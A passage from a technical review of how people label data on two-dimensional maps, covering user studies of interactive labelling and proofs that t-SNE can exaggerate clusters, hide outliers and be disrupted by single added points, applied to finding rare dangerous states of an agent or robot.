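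The comparison favours people because it covers only the first 50 labels. Active learning needs a working classifier to identify doubtful items, and at first it did worse than random choice. Random choice is also slow to find every class. The first ten picks include, on average, only 6.5 of the ten digits, whereas a person who sees ten clusters can take one item from each. On the hard task, active learning overtook random choice only after about 50 labels, so the study does not show which approach would have been ahead after several hundred.

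On the harder tasks, people's results also varied more than the algorithms' results. Some participants did poorly when they controlled the choice, and so did some experts who used the cluster tree.

Each participant used four visual aids, three of which show the classifiers' current predictions. The table gives their accuracy on a task with five digits and the participants' ratings.

| Aid | What it adds to the map | Accuracy after 10 labels | Accuracy late in the session | Rating, 1 to 5 |
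|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D colour map | Colours that show position, for finding an item in another projection | 0.68 | 0.82 | 1.7 |
| Class colouring | One colour for each predicted digit | 0.73 | 0.83 | 4.3 |
| Convex hulls | An outline around all items with the same predicted digit | 0.70 | 0.85 | 4.4 |
| Butterfly plot | A tighter outline that also shows the centre of each class | 0.70 | 0.84 | 3.7 |

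The differences in accuracy are small. Participants also used the aids in a fixed order, so practice may explain part of the gain over the 2D colour map. With ten digits, the colour map did slightly better at the start, perhaps because predictions based on only a few labels are mostly wrong, so people who follow them look in the wrong places.

### Labelling 450 items in five minutes

In another part of the experiment, participants assigned the labels themselves. They had five minutes with each of four interfaces to label as many items as they could, again with all ten digits. Two used a map, and the other two used an active-learning algorithm to suggest items. In each pair, one interface let participants label one item at a time and the other let them label groups.

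People using the lasso labelled about 450 items on average, or one every two-thirds of a second, and sometimes labelled 50 or more at once. The slowest of them labelled more items than the fastest person using any other interface.

However, both active-learning interfaces produced more accurate classifiers for most of the five minutes. Bernard and colleagues noticed that people spent a lot of time selecting and filtering near-identical images, and that many never labelled some of the digits, because nobody had told them to cover all ten. A classifier cannot recognise a digit it has no examples of, so if all ten digits are equally common, leaving out two limits accuracy to 80%, however many examples there are of the other eight.

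In CLRVis, Zhang and colleagues expected labelling near-copies to add little, and the results with digits show that this problem does occur when people do the labelling. A hundred more labels in a familiar cluster may be worth less than one label in an unlabelled cluster.

The lasso interface displayed the images people had selected, and they removed the wrong ones before labelling the rest. CLRVis lacks this safeguard. The check works well for digits because a stray 4 on a page of 9s is easy to spot, but it would work less well for states whose quality depends on a small detail or on movement. Bernard and colleagues report the accuracy of the classifiers but not how many of the 450 labels were wrong, so the experiment does not measure how often people overlook a misplaced item.

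### A map compared with two other displays

*Interactive visual labelling versus active learning* (Chegini, Bernard and colleagues, 2020) compared a t-SNE map with two other displays of the same data. Nine people who knew machine learning used each display to choose 30 items from each of two datasets. One dataset had 200 handwritten digits (0, 1, 6 and 7), each reduced to 12 numbers with PCA. The other had 192 countries in four income classes, with ten statistics for each, such as life expectancy and access to electricity.

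Labelling with the map produced the most accurate classifier for both datasets. Participants usually started at the centres of visible clusters, then looked for outliers and points that seemed to be in the wrong cluster. They also rated the map highest, but the difference was statistically significant only for labelling experience with the digits. They rated the map slightly lower for the countries, whose clusters were less distinct.

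A scatterplot matrix, which draws a small plot for every pair of variables, did slightly worse. The ten country statistics give 45 such plots. Most participants picked one plot, often one near the middle of the matrix, and stayed with it, so they chose items using only two variables. They found it easier to choose countries than digits because the country axes had meaningful names.

A parallel coordinates display shows each item as a line that crosses one vertical axis per variable. It did about as well as the scatterplot matrix, or slightly worse. Participants tended to select the peaks and valleys of the lines, which led them to neglect countries in the two middle income classes. Half of the participants gave the display the top rating for the country data, and the other half rated it poorly.

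All three displays beat the average of three active-learning strategies, although active learning was catching up on the digits by the end. Thirty labels is again a short session, in which active learning often did worse than random choice. The ranking of the displays is tentative because there were only nine participants.

The program supplied the true label after each selection, as it had in the first part of the 2018 experiment. The accuracy figures from both therefore measure only how well people chose items. A person who teaches an agent also has to judge the items, and mistakes in judgement could cancel the advantage of choosing well.

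Chegini and colleagues noticed one error, which they call false labelling, with all three displays. Participants assumed that a point close to a cluster belonged to it, so they did not select the point. In this experiment, the only effect was that the classifier missed a useful example. A CLRVis user who made the same assumption would give the point the cluster's rank.

### Where people look first

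From their notes and recordings of the 2018 experiment, Bernard and colleagues identified ten strategies that people use to choose items. Six depend on the layout of the points:

- start with dense areas;
- start at the centre of a cluster;
- spread the labels evenly over the map;
- look at the borders between clusters;
- look at outliers;
- pick ideal examples of a class.

The other four respond to the classifiers' predictions. People looked where two predicted classes overlapped, picked points far from the rest of their predicted class, tried to sharpen the borders between classes, or tried to shrink the area that a class covered. Chegini and colleagues saw another habit, picking whatever lay in the middle of the display. Some participants fell back on it when parallel coordinates frustrated them.

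These habits affect a labeller's chance of finding a few bad states in a good region. Someone who checks only the centre will miss bad states at the edge, however many points they view, while someone who starts with outliers may find them immediately. If the bad states are in the middle, their position gives no reason to look at them. Random audits avoid this problem because they select points regardless of position.

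Participants also paid more attention to overlaps and outliers among the predicted classes when predictions were displayed, and Bernard and colleagues warn that they may neglect the structure of the data itself. Leaving predictions out, as Kompatscher and colleagues did in their cluster tree, may also have drawbacks, since people in the digits experiment strongly preferred the aids with predictions and may have chosen slightly better with them.

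The near-optimal program labels items in a different order from most people. In *Learning from the Best*, Bernard, Hutter and colleagues (2018) studied how it labelled five datasets on maps. Each time, it first labelled one item from every class. It then concentrated on dense clusters and left most outliers and overlapping areas until the end. The program considers only the next label when choosing an item, which can lead to poor choices. In a set of iris flowers, it labelled 31 of one species and only three of each of the other two.

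An interface could show how many labels each class has, to encourage people to cover every class early. This is harder for an agent's states, because people may not know in advance what kinds of behaviour there are. The interface could mark unlabelled parts of the map, but a rare behaviour that does not form its own cluster would still go unnoticed.

Labelling outliers last is a sensible way to raise average accuracy, but it can be dangerous when the rare items matter most. In one of the five datasets, which contained credit card transactions, most of the frauds formed a separate cluster, but a few lay inside the large cluster of legitimate payments. After 25 labels the classifiers still classed those few as legitimate, although their overall score had stayed at about 0.96 out of 1 since the tenth label. A labeller who selected the whole large cluster and labelled it legitimate would have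 approved the same frauds.

### Whether two people see the same clusters

People labelling a map do not always agree on where a region begins and ends. Jeon, Quadri and colleagues (2023), in *CLAMS*, call this disagreement cluster ambiguity. They studied what makes two groups of points look separate, such as their distance apart and difference in size. They then built a program that predicts how much people will disagree about the clusters in a single-colour scatterplot. It did better than widely used clustering techniques and about as well as human annotators. A labelling tool could use such a program to warn people when a region's boundaries are doubtful.

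How much people disagree depends heavily on the plot. Tseng and Szafir asked people which of two scatterplots had the better-separated blue and orange points. Everyone chose the same plot in one pair, but they split eight to seven on another.

Such differences can change the training data even if nobody misjudges a picture. Suppose one labeller sees a group of 400 states as a single cluster, and another sees two clusters of 200. The first gives all 400 states the same rank, while the second can rank one cluster above the other, which produces 40,000 comparisons missing from the first labeller's data.

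For *HPSCAN* (2023), 384 people marked the clusters they saw in 7,320 scatterplots, and the clusters that standard algorithms found did not match theirs. The simulated labeller in the CLRVis experiments used one such algorithm to form its regions, so they may differ from those a person would draw on the same map.

*Priming and Anchoring Effects in Visualization* reports five studies of how people judge the separation of classes in a scatterplot. Under some conditions, people judged the same plot differently depending on which plots they had seen before. This could also happen to someone who labels a new map in every round. After a map with sharply separated clusters, they might label two groups on the next map as one, even though they would have separated them if they had seen that map first.

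### Experts, novices and the appeal of clusters

People who make maps often try several methods or settings and keep the map that looks best. In *A Behavioral Investigation of Dimensionality Reduction*, Lewis, Van der Maaten and de Sa (2012) tested whether people make this choice well, using maps of seven datasets made with nine projection methods. For each dataset, participants saw all nine maps and chose the two most useful and the one least useful. Five participants were experts in projection methods and 31 were undergraduates with no knowledge of them. The experts and about half of the undergraduates received a description of the data.

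The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The experts scored 0.39, while the novices scored −0.28 without a description of the data and −0.40 with one. Lewis and colleagues conclude from these scores that novices disagree more than they would by choosing at random.

The negative figures are impossible under the standard formula. With $n$ raters, Fleiss' kappa cannot fall below $-1/(n-1)$, which is about −0.07 for groups of 15 or 16, because that many people choosing between three ratings cannot all disagree. The researchers either calculated kappa another way or made an error. The experts may still have agreed more than the novices, but the figures do not support the claim that novices did worse than chance.

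Comparing the ratings with the quality of the maps gives better evidence that experts and novices differ. Lewis and colleagues measured quality by trustworthiness, which they describe as the share of a point's nearest neighbours in the data that are still among its nearest neighbours on the map. Experts tended to choose more trustworthy maps as useful, with a correlation of 0.41, while the correlation for both groups of novices was slightly below zero. Novices who knew what the data were tended to choose maps that filled the available space. But in a second experiment, which used only t-SNE maps, the experts' ratings did not correlate strongly with trustworthiness either.

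The second experiment varied a t-SNE setting that controls how clustered the map looks. Experts preferred clusters for some datasets and gradual shapes for others. Novices overwhelmingly rated the more clustered maps as the least useful, although Bernard and colleagues cite this study as showing that people take visible clusters as a sign of quality.

Bernard and colleagues' participants all did most of their labelling with t-SNE and said they were looking for the projection that separated clusters best, although t-SNE was also the default. This is consistent with Lewis and colleagues' result if preferences depend on the task. Lewis and colleagues gave their participants no task, to avoid biasing them towards separated clusters, whereas separate groups help a person who has to sort digits. This suggests that labellers are especially likely to favour a map with clear clusters, whether or not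 the clusters are real.

De Bodt and colleagues note that studies of how people use such maps are relatively rare, and they call for larger ones in which participants have specific goals. These studies are needed because researchers frequently use maps to confirm hypotheses as well as to form them, in ways that may lead to bias or false conclusions, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*.

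### What makes a map look good

In *Predicting User Preferences of Dimensionality Reduction Embedding Quality*, Morariu, Bibal and colleagues (2023) used 11 collections of images and drew a thumbnail of each image at its place on the map, so that people could check the maps against the data. The 54 participants, most of whom knew about machine learning and visualisation, saw eight maps of a collection at a time. They divided 15 points among the maps they liked and could cross out bad ones.

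Participants agreed fairly well. On average, 18.5% of their judgements went against the majority, where an even split would have given 50%. The share ranged from 11% for photographs of single objects to 24% for photographs of buildings in Oxford. UMAP was the most popular method, followed by t-SNE, and both were well ahead of PCA.

Morariu and colleagues then trained models to predict these preferences from 23 measures of map quality. One model had a 0.90 probability of ranking a randomly chosen good map above a randomly chosen bad one. The most useful measures described how the points looked, such as how sparse or thin the pattern was. Leaving out the measures of how faithfully a map preserves distances and neighbours lowered the models' performance by only about 2%. The researchers conclude that people pay more attention to the visual arrangement than to accuracy.

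The 2% is probably an underestimate of the role of accuracy. Some measures that the researchers class as visual depend on the true classes of the images, for example by checking whether each point lies closest to the centre of its own class. A map that scores well on such a measure places images of the same class together, which participants could see in the thumbnails.

Morariu and colleagues believe that the thumbnails would have revealed any misleading map, and they ask whether a map can show meaningful clusters that do not exist in the data. Thumbnails reveal a cluster that mixes different kinds of image, but they help much less when a map splits a continuous range into separate clusters, because each cluster then looks uniform. For example, photographs of a face turning slowly from left to right might appear as three separate clusters, and every thumbnail would resemble its neighbours.

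Doh, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections*, found that practitioners favour visually interesting maps over maps that are faithful to the data. The bias was stronger when colours marked the classes and when people had less time. Both conditions are common in labelling tools, which colour points by prediction and encourage people to work fast. One precaution is to choose the map using a numerical measure such as trustworthiness before the labeller sees it, so that its appearance doesn't influence the choice.

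### Matching a map to the data behind it

*Perception and Misperception of Clustering in Nonlinear Dimension Reduction*, a chapter of Jayani Lakshika's doctoral thesis, describes a test of whether people understand the data correctly, which their preferences do not show. The 127 participants, recruited online, saw a map on one side of the screen and a tour on the other. A tour is an animation that moves through many flat projections of a dataset, much as turning an object reveals its shape. Participants had to decide whether both displays showed the same data. The data had four dimensions and three clusters of different shapes, and the experiment varied the distance between the clusters.

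As the clusters moved further apart, people recognised them more accurately with UMAP, as one would expect, but less accurately with t-SNE. From the smallest separation to the largest, the odds of a correct answer roughly tripled with UMAP and fell by a factor of about 14 with t-SNE. If half the answers were correct at the smallest separation, 76% would be correct at the largest with UMAP and 7% with t-SNE. The size of the t-SNE effect is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a factor of 4 to a factor of 46.

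In one example, UMAP showed three well-separated clusters. The t-SNE map made the gaps between them less obvious and split one in two, so viewers saw four groups. But with another dataset, t-SNE matched the tour better than UMAP did, especially when the clusters were close together. The chapter used each method's default settings, so other settings might have changed the results.

The analysis covers only trials in which both displays showed the same data, so a participant who always answered "same" would have scored 100%. But a tendency to answer "same" cannot explain the opposite trends, because every participant saw maps from both methods.

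The split cluster in the first t-SNE example would require only one extra judgement from a labeller, but the narrowed gaps could lead them to lasso two different groups together.

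## What t-SNE hides about cluster strength and outliers

Mathematicians have proved that a t-SNE map shows separate clumps of points when the data contain well-separated clusters. Bergam and colleagues proved that clumps can also appear on the map when the data are not strongly clustered. They also proved a limit on how far away an outlier can appear on the map, which matters to anyone looking for rare, dangerous states.

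### When real clusters appear on the map

Shaham and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding separates well-separated clusters*, gave one of the first guarantees by proving that the best possible layout under SNE, the method from which t-SNE developed, keeps well-separated clusters apart. However, the result is informative only when there are many more clusters than points in each cluster, and a program may never find the best layout.

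Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analysed early exaggeration, the opening phase of t-SNE that strengthens the pull between neighbours. They proved that each cluster shrinks towards a small clump, but their proof doesn't rule out two clusters shrinking onto the same spot.

Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, ruled this out by also tracking the centres of the clusters. They call a map a full visualisation if every point is at least twice as far from any point outside its cluster as from any point inside it. t-SNE produces such a map, with high probability, if the data meet three conditions:

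- **Even spacing within clusters.** Each cluster has a typical squared distance $b$. No two of its points have a squared distance below $b/(1+\gamma)$, and each point has at least 51% of the cluster within $b$.
- **Separation.** The squared distance between points in different clusters is at least $1+\gamma\log n$ times the larger of the two values of $b$, where $n$ is the number of points.
- **Size.** Every cluster has at least a tenth of the average number of points.

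With 1,000 points, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $b = 1$, squared distances would have to be at least 0.91 within clusters and at least 1.69 between them. These figures only illustrate the form of the conditions, because the proof applies to very large datasets with many dimensions.

t-SNE can separate clusters whose centres are much closer together than the clusters are wide. For round, bell-shaped clouds in $d$ dimensions, the centres need to be only about $d^{1/4}$ apart, although each cloud has a radius of about $d^{1/2}$. In 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, the centres could be 10 apart and the radius 100. A random projection onto a plane would need the centres to be about 100 apart to keep the clouds separate.

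The size condition is a problem for a labeller looking for rare states. If a CLRVis sample of 2,000 states falls into five clusters, the average cluster has 400 states and the smallest needs at least 40, so the guarantee does not cover a group of five dangerous states.

Ordinary use of t-SNE differs from the proof in other ways. The proof describes the map at the end of early exaggeration, before the program has finished, and uses an exaggeration factor that grows with the dataset, whereas the usual setting is a fixed 12. Yang and colleagues (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, found that real datasets often violate the proof's conditions. Some of their datasets had clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show even with adjusted settings.

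### Adding a constant to every squared distance

To compare the clusters on a map with those in the data, Bergam and colleagues use several measures, chiefly the silhouette score. For a point $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other points in its cluster, and let $b_i$ be its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)} ,$$

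and the score of the whole dataset is the average over all points. A score of 1 means that the clusters are as tight and separate as possible, and 0 means that points are no closer to their own cluster than to the next one. A negative score means that points are closer to another cluster than to their own.

The paper's first example has 100 points in 100 dimensions. The t-SNE map shows two tight clumps with a silhouette score of 0.918, but the same two groups score 0.006 in the original data.

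The explanation lies in how t-SNE turns distances into probabilities of being neighbours. Suppose that the squared distance between every pair of states grows by the same constant $C$. With $d_{ij}$ as the original distance, the probability that state $i$ picks state $j$ becomes

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\; e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i} .$$

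The factor $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$ appears in every term of the numerator and denominator, so it cancels. This holds for any curve width $\sigma_i$, so the search for the width that gives the chosen perplexity also ends at the same value. The rest of the program uses only these probabilities, so it produces exactly the same map if it starts from the same random layout.

For example, suppose the squared distance is 1 between any two states in the same cluster and 9 between any two states in different clusters. The last column of the table shows how much more weight t-SNE gives to a state in the same cluster than to one in the other cluster when $\sigma_i = 1$.

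| Constant added | Squared distance within clusters | Squared distance between clusters | Ratio of distances | Silhouette score | Ratio of t-SNE weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.67 | 54.6 |
| 100 | 101 | 109 | 1.04 | 0.04 | 54.6 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 10,009 | 1.0004 | 0.0004 | 54.6 |

In the first row, a state in the other cluster is three times as far away as one in the same cluster. In the second row it is only 4% farther away, but the map is the same.

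Real points can have such distances if there are enough dimensions. One way to add 100 to every squared distance is to give each state an extra coordinate of its own, set to $\sqrt{50}$ for that state and to zero for the others. Any two states then differ by $\sqrt{50}$ in two of the new coordinates, which adds $50 + 50 = 100$ to their squared distance. In effect, each state gains a feature that no other state shares.

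Multiplying all distances by the same number also leaves the map unchanged, because the widths scale in proportion. Combining the two operations can bring any dataset arbitrarily close to a regular simplex, where all points are equally far apart, without changing its t-SNE map.

### Matching maps from different data

The first theorem of Bergam and colleagues follows from this. For any dataset divided into clusters, and any fraction, such as one hundredth, there is another dataset with the same number of points whose silhouette score is exactly that fraction of the original score, and t-SNE has the same possible maps for both at every perplexity. The possible maps are the layouts at which the program could come to rest because the forces on every point balance.

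A t-SNE map with two perfect clusters and a silhouette score of 1 can come from data with any silhouette score from almost 0 to 1, so a labeller cannot tell from the map how strongly the data were clustered.

To test this on real measurements, the researchers took 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers, and built what they call an impostor dataset. They shrank the differences between the squared distances and added 1 to each, which made all the cells almost equally far apart. The t-SNE maps of the real and impostor data were practically indistinguishable and showed the same clusters. The PCA maps looked different, and a plot of the distances clearly showed that the impostor had almost no cluster structure. UMAP also drew similar clusters for both datasets, but in different positions.

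PCA does not fully protect against this when it is used only to reduce the number of dimensions before t-SNE, as in CLRVis. It removes some of the added distance, so the cancellation is no longer exact. But in tests on 1,000 points from two bell-shaped clouds, Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with very different silhouette scores whose maps looked alike.

### Different maps from nearly identical data

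Conversely, the second theorem shows that for any two maps t-SNE can produce with the same number of points and the same perplexity, there are two datasets that produce them and differ arbitrarily little in their squared distances. Both datasets can be small perturbations of the same regular simplex.

The researchers demonstrated this with 200 points whose squared distances were all within 1% of one another. Slight changes to these distances produced strikingly different maps. UMAP was also unstable on the same datasets. Real data can resemble this arrangement, because distances between points tend to become more alike as the number of dimensions grows.

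Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, proved that when all the distances between points are exactly equal, the best layout puts all the points in the same place. Every point then has the same probability of being any other point's neighbour. When the distances differ slightly, a low perplexity makes t-SNE narrow the curves that convert distances into probabilities until the small differences noticeably change those probabilities. t-SNE can therefore draw an elaborate map from points that are almost equally far apart.

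Li and Mossel also found that a map can show the right clusters while its layout within each cluster means little. They took 1,000 points from two opposite caps of a 20-dimensional sphere, and t-SNE drew the caps as two separate clusters. But when they coloured the points by another coordinate, the colours were mixed within each cluster, because the map had lost the local arrangement. A labeller who drew a line around half of one cluster would have selected a nearly arbitrary set of points.

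A single dataset can have many possible maps. In *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, Haridas and Murray (2026) studied data with no separate clusters, spread evenly in all directions around a centre. They constructed infinitely many layouts at which the forces balance, some with false clusters, although their main result depends on two conjectures. They also saw cases in which a layout with lower energy, the quantity t-SNE minimises, showed the clusters less well, so running t-SNE several times and keeping the map with the lowest energy is not a reliable way to find the most accurate one.

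### One point that destroys two clusters

Besides showing false or exaggerated clusters, t-SNE can hide real ones. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two well-separated clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. They then added one "poison point" at the average of all the others. The two clusters were gone from the new t-SNE map, but the PCA map still showed both.

The average has this effect because in high-dimensional data it can be the nearest neighbour of every point. Suppose each of the two clusters has 200 states, with squared distances of 101 within clusters and 109 between them. The squared distance from each state to the average of all the states is only about 52. At a perplexity of 30, the average gets about 54% of each state's neighbour probability, the state's own cluster gets about 33%, and the other cluster gets about 13%. The strongest pull on every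 state is therefore towards the average, and this joins the two clusters.

The researchers proved that t-SNE can completely hide a difference in cluster strength at perplexity 1, an extreme setting in which only the nearest neighbour counts. They describe one dataset with a silhouette score of 0 and another with a score of 0.42. Once each dataset's average point is added to it, t-SNE can produce exactly the same set of maps for both. Practical perplexities are much higher, but the experiment with 400 points shows that the problem does not depend on this extreme setting.

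They also tested 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, which a language model had turned into lists of 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 poison points, each placed between groups of articles, halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE map. A single poison point affected UMAP less, but several could change the shapes of its clusters considerably.

A poison point needs careful placement, and most points have much less influence. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) deleted single points from four simulated and real datasets and measured how far the rest of the map moved. The average change was between 4% and 7% of the map's overall size with 1,000 points, and between 3% and 4% with 5,000. An agent's states might still include a hub that nobody placed there, such as a half-faded frame that resembles both the scene before it and the scene after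 it.

### Why distant points end up beside ordinary ones

Outliers are a more serious problem for a labeller, because t-SNE can hide them even when no points have been deliberately placed. A state's neighbour probabilities always add up to 1, and the program widens an isolated state's curve to match its surroundings. So if a state is already a thousand units from all the others, moving it ten times farther in the same direction hardly changes its probabilities.

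After t-SNE averages the probabilities in the two directions, a state's total affinity to all the others is

$$\sum_{j} p_{ij} = \frac{1+\sum_j p_{i|j}}{2n} .$$

An average state has a total affinity of $1/n$. If no other state counts the outlier as a neighbour, the sum on the right is zero, but the outlier's total is still $1/(2n)$, half the average. On the map, affinity depends directly on distance. If the other points form a wide cloud and the outlier lies ten cloud widths away, its total affinity on the map is at most about 1% of the average, so t-SNE pulls it inwards to reduce the mismatch.

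Bergam and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem about an outlier number, $\alpha$, which is the width of the empty gap between a point and all the others, divided by the greatest distance between any two of the others (or by 1, if that distance is less than 1). They prove that, for any large dataset, every t-SNE map on which the program could settle has an outlier number of at most about 3.27.

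Even with the theorem's limit, an outlier could be easy to see. If the other points covered 10 centimetres of the screen, the outlier could appear 33 centimetres away. Outliers were harder to see in the experiments, where the outlier number on the map was seldom above 0.2, which would be a gap of 2 centimetres, and some outliers landed among the other points.

The researchers' main real example is a set of 284,807 financial transactions, of which 492, or 0.17%, were fraudulent. They mapped a sample of 5,050 that included 50 frauds. In the original 30 dimensions, a gap separated each fraud from the ordinary transactions. t-SNE mixed the frauds with the ordinary transactions, whereas PCA kept most of them separate.

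When the researchers added up to 100 distant outliers to two clusters, the outliers dominated the PCA map because they accounted for most of the variance. t-SNE kept the clusters visible but made the outliers look like part of those clusters. Even adding 1,100 outliers to the BBC articles did not weaken the clusters on the t-SNE map. This helps someone studying the topics, but someone looking for odd articles would have no reason to suspect that a third of the points were outliers.

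Other researchers had seen the same behaviour earlier. *A more globally accurate dimensionality reduction method using triplets* (2018) describes a test that moved one point from a cluster of 8s far away in a random direction. t-SNE put the point inside the cluster of 0s, the nearest one in the original space, and also rearranged the clusters relative to one another. TriMap, the method the paper introduces, showed the point far from the rest.

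A map can also hide outliers when a program adds new points to it after it is finished. *Visualizing and Exploring Dynamic High-Dimensional Datasets with LION-tSNE* (2017) tested this with 1,000 images of random noise, each farther from its nearest handwritten digit than any digit was from its own nearest neighbour. Several methods of adding points put most of these images in or near the existing clusters of digits. A labelling tool that added each day's new states to the same map could hide a new kind of failure in this way.

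### Consequences for finding dangerous states

Suppose a warehouse robot has 2,000 recorded states, and in five of them it has driven into an area where people work. These five may look unlike all the others, yet t-SNE may place them at the edge of a large cluster of ordinary driving, where they would get the same label as the rest of the cluster.

Bergam and colleagues observed that t-SNE often puts outliers at the edges of clusters, while UMAP tends to put them deeper inside. A labeller who checks the edges of clusters therefore has some chance of finding the five states on a t-SNE map, but this would help less on a UMAP map.

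Unfamiliar states that are not extreme outliers can also appear inside a cluster. Liu and colleagues gave a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object images of those objects and of textures such as fabric. On the t-SNE map of the network's representation, some textures appeared inside compact clusters of deer, trucks or cars. In the original space, these textures resembled both the objects and other textures, but the map made them look like ordinary members of a cluster.

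They traced this to sudden jumps. In a simulation with two overlapping clouds, they moved a new point steadily from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. Its place on the map stayed near the first cluster until about halfway, then jumped across the gap when the point moved by only 1% of the total distance. A state almost evenly balanced between safe and dangerous behaviour can therefore appear to belong firmly with the safe states.

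Exaggerating clusters also affects labelling, though less obviously. In the example with squared distances of 101 and 109, two states in the same cluster differ almost as much as two states in different clusters. Whether one label suits the whole cluster depends on what makes up the 100 units common to both distances. If they are camera noise, the label is probably safe. If they reflect details that differ in every state and matter to the judgement, such as which object the robot is carrying, the label may be wrong for many of the states.

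### The case for t-SNE

The cancellation that makes impostors possible is also a reason t-SNE works well. *Shift-invariant similarities circumvent distance concentration in stochastic neighbor embedding and variants* (Lee and Verleysen, 2011) argues that it helps t-SNE and related methods outperform older ones, which try to preserve the distances themselves. In high-dimensional data the distances become nearly equal, and the cancellation removes the part they all share.

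A camera image might have 10,000 pixels, each with independent random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.07. The noise adds about 100 to the squared distance between any two images, and this amount varies by only about 1.4 from pair to pair. If the scenes have squared distances of 1 within clusters and 9 between them, the recorded images will have squared distances of about 101 and 109. The silhouette score is then close to zero, even though the clusters are real and t-SNE recovers them.

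The impostor datasets also preserve the order of each state's neighbours, because adding the same amount to every squared distance does not change their ranking. A labeller who uses the map only to find similar states is therefore no worse off with the impostor than with the real data. Labellers who use the map to draw other conclusions are more likely to be misled. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that practitioners frequently use the maps to study relationships between clusters, although the maps often misrepresent the distances between them.

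Some of the failures also need unusual inputs. A program built the impostor cells, and the researchers chose the changes to the simplex and the positions of the poison points to cause failures. The second theorem proves that nearly equal datasets with very different maps exist, but not that they are common. The failure with outliers did not depend on unusual inputs, since the frauds were real, unaltered transactions.

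### Checks for each failure

No single check exposes all of these problems.

| Problem | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weak clusters look strong | Silhouette score or distances in the original space | Whether the differences within a cluster are noise or matter |
| Tiny changes in the data rearrange the map | Repeated runs, with new random starts and slightly altered data | Clusters that are stable but exaggerated |
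| One point joins separate clusters | A PCA view, and a count of how many states share the same nearest neighbour | Clusters that PCA merges as well |
| Outliers appear among ordinary states | A PCA view and outlier scores from the original space | Dangerous states that closely resemble safe ones |

Rerunning t-SNE cannot distinguish an impostor dataset from the real one, because t-SNE works from identical probabilities for both. Maps of the impostor will agree with one another as well as maps of the real data do. The two datasets can be told apart by their distances in the original space, so a labelling tool could show the silhouette score from that space beside each region the user selects.

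A simple outlier score is the distance from a state to its nearest neighbour in the original space. This works for a single odd state but can miss a small group, such as five similar dangerous states, because its members are close to one another. The distance to the tenth nearest neighbour avoids this problem, because each of the five has only four others like it. In general, the neighbour's rank should be at least the size of the largest rare group the labeller wants to catch, so finding a tight group of 50 frauds would require the 50th neighbour or a later one.

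Such a score takes little human time to use. If the program flags the 20 highest-scoring states out of 2,000, a person can look at all of them in 40 seconds, at two seconds each. The tool could also mark these states on the map, so that the labeller notices them before selecting the cluster around them.

Liu and colleagues designed a different score to find points whose map position is less certain than it looks. Their program moderately changes a point's original numbers and measures how far the point moves on the map. A large jump suggests that the point could have landed in another cluster. In the three clusters they examined, a randomly chosen texture image had on average a 75% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen ordinary image. The two standard methods they tried reached 70% and 41%. Their score would still miss many misplaced images.

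The exact calculation took 35 seconds per point on a laptop, or about 49 hours for 5,000 points. With approximations and a first pass that picks out likely candidates, the average fell to 0.47 seconds per point, or about 39 minutes for all 5,000. That is practical for one map, but slow for a tool that draws a new map in every round of labelling.

Outside information is another way to check the groups in a t-SNE map. *J-PLUS* (2026), a search for unusual objects in a survey of the sky, used t-SNE to find groups and then compared them with a catalogue of known objects. The astronomers had also used that catalogue to choose the perplexity, so its agreement with the map is weaker evidence. They also inspected the objects' measurements, which let them judge groups that contained no known objects. For an agent's states, one could similarly compare the groups with a log of collisions and look at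 the recorded scenes.

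## How many neighbours any two-dimensional map must misplace

Unless the data are unusually simple, a two-dimensional map has too little room to keep every state near its neighbours and away from all other states. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, worked out how many dimensions a map would need to do this without error. This limit applies to every projection, whereas the proofs about cluster strength and outliers concern t-SNE, and another projection might avoid some of those failures.

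### Six poses around a resting pose

They start from a neighbour graph, which records for every pair of states whether the two are neighbours. A map preserves the graph if there is a radius $r$ such that

$$\text{neighbours lie closer than } r, \qquad \text{non-neighbours lie at least } \alpha r \text{ apart.}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a viewer could recover the whole graph by drawing a circle of radius $r$ around each point and noting which points fall inside. With a smaller $\alpha$, some non-neighbours may also fall inside the circle, and with a larger one, there must be an empty gap around it. Values of 2 or more are almost never possible, because two non-neighbours that share a neighbour both lie within $r$ of it and so are less than $2r$ apart.

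The difficulty is easiest to see in a star, a graph in which one state has many neighbours that are not neighbours of one another. For example, a robot arm with six joints can reach six other poses from its resting pose by bending one joint 10 degrees. Each is 10 degrees from the resting pose, but any two of them differ in two joints and are 14.1 degrees apart. If poses within 12 degrees count as neighbours, the resting pose has six neighbours, and no two of the six are neighbours of each other.

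A flat map cannot show six points that are all neighbours of a central point but not of one another. All six must lie less than $r$ from the centre, and the lines from the centre to the points divide 360 degrees into six angles, so at least one angle is 60 degrees or less. Two points separated by such an angle are no farther apart than the more distant of them is from the centre, so they are less than $r$ apart and the map shows them as neighbours. Five points fit on a flat map, at angles of 72 degrees, and twelve fit in a three-dimensional plot. If non-neighbours may come as close as $r/2$, a flat map has room for 19.

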